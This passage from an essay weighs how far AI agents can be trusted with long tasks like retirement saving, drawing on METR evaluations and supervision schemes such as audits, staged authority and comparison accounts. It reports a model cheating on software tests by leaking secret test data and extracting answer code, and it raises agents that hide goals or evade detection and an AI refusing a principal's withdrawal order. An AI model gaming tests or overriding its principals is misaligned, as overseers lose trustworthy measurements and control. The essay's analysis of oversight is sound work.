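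Cheating can widen the range further. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or over 270, depending on how METR counted these runs, and that METR trusted neither figure. This is a laboratory example of the interim proxy problem, because the score rose without a matching rise in the ability it was supposed to measure. A savings agent rewarded by its provider for a high month-end balance might find similar shortcuts, such as delaying a bill until the first of the next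 month.

METR published a larger update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new collection includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a news report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The collection also includes tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

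Agents do worse on real work than on tests. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) notes that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

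In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used company data to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's own experts would finish the same work faster. Even so, a provider's test scores are a poor guide to how its agent will perform in a customer's messy accounts.

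Saving every month for thirty years is mostly a short task done 360 times, just as METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The plan's length alone therefore doesn't put it beyond AI agents. Reliability is the harder requirement. An agent that gets each month right 99% of the time has less than a 3% chance of getting all 360 right. METR does not publish horizons for 99% success because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Its tests are also more forgiving than managing real savings. Very few of METR's original tasks penalize mistakes, and none involve other agents, as Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph*. A savings agent may deal with sellers' agents that profit from its errors.

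Luck can look like skill in AI tests too, although evaluators can sometimes tell them apart. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 each on speeding up the training of a small language model, a contest with a long public record of human improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR checked the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found they were random noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Luck is harder to rule out in retirement saving, because researchers can repeat a training run many times but an employee saves for retirement only once.

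### Supervision without impatience

Good supervision lengthens the safe horizon, which is how long a principal can leave an agent alone without risking a large loss that they would not notice or could not undo. It should do this without shortening the agent's own horizon.

A comparison account comes closest to meeting both aims. The employee could put a tenth of their savings in a cheap index fund under the same withdrawal rules and compare the two accounts' returns after fees. This removes the market's ups and downs from the comparison, and T depends on the square of the noise that remains. If the agent also has to invest much as the index fund does, so that luck moves the gap between them by only 1 point a year, the employee can detect a hidden cost of 0.5% in 16 years instead of 400. That is still slow for one person, but a regulator could combine the comparisons for many customers and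 several providers. The restriction leaves the agent little room to beat the index fund, but this matters little to someone who hired it to make them save and not to pick shares. Looking at the comparison every five or ten years does no harm, but looking every month would bring back the pressure for quick results.

Milestones work better when they measure the agent's actions than when they measure the balance. An employee can check within a month whether the agent moved the agreed sum, charged the agreed fee and kept to the permitted investments. None of this depends on luck, so frequent checks lengthen the safe horizon without penalizing an agent that follows the plan. A milestone for the balance, such as $50,000 by the fifth year, shortens the agent's horizon. An agent with $44,000 in the final months could reach the target only by gambling, and the employee would bear any loss.

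Other AI systems could do these checks at much lower cost than people, and they would not tire of reading statements. But their usefulness depends on their independence. Two checkers that each miss 10% of errors will both miss only 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but that figure could be close to 10% if they run on the same model and share its blind spots. Anthropic's shop experiment also showed how lenient an AI supervisor can be. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. This extra work matters because Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

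An auditor also needs access that the provider cannot withdraw. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from their report, saying it was proprietary, and each company still decides whether to grant such access. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before publication. A ten-day audit can establish what a model can do, but it would not reveal a savings agent that starts to favor its provider's products in the third year. Audits would have to continue for as long as the agent held the money. Audits that examine its conduct rather than its returns need not make it less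 patient.

Reversible actions lengthen the safe horizon in another way. They make mistakes less harmful when the employee discovers them late, though they don't help the employee detect them. An agent could invest only in funds that it can sell within days, and wait a week before making any unusual transfer final. But some investments pay more because the owner cannot sell them quickly, and these suit patient investors. Requiring every action to be reversible gives up that extra return, and in this sense it shortens the agent's horizon. Only the agent's choices should be reversible, because the commitment is gone if the employee can reverse the saving itself on payday.

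Staged authority lets the agent handle small sums at first and larger ones as its record grows. This suits frequent actions. About 300 in a row without an error are enough to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An agent that pays a bill every day could reach that in ten months, but one that makes a single transfer a month would need 25 years. For rare decisions, such as how to pay out a pension, an agent can never build such a record. The prospect of more authority lengthens a provider's horizon by giving it a reason to behave well for years, but that reason disappears at the last stage, when the provider has nothing further to gain. The method is also weak against an AI system that has goals of its own and waits for larger sums before acting on them. METR said it found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating somewhat reassuring for a related reason, since it would worry that later models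 had learned to avoid detection if they misbehaved much less.

All this supervision makes agents slower and less autonomous. In *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, Tallinn and Ngo propose building AI systems that act only on tasks people have given them, under continuous monitoring, and they accept that this trades some autonomy for safety. They point out that agents that don't have to wait for human decisions are faster than closely supervised rivals, as in high-frequency trading, so competition will push people to supervise less. That pressure should be mild for a savings agent, which loses almost nothing by waiting a day.

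Their proposal is harder to reconcile with commitment. The delegate they describe would let its user make a series of bad choices, which they consider an advantage because it leaves people in control. They are wary of any AI that acts after its principal has told it not to, but allow that an AI might sometimes refuse to act when told to. Under that rule, an agent that transfers the employee's money after a payday order to stop would be out of bounds, but one that declines to release money already saved might be acceptable. It would be safer still for the custodian to refuse the withdrawal, or for a notice period to delay it, so that the AI never has to disobey anyone.
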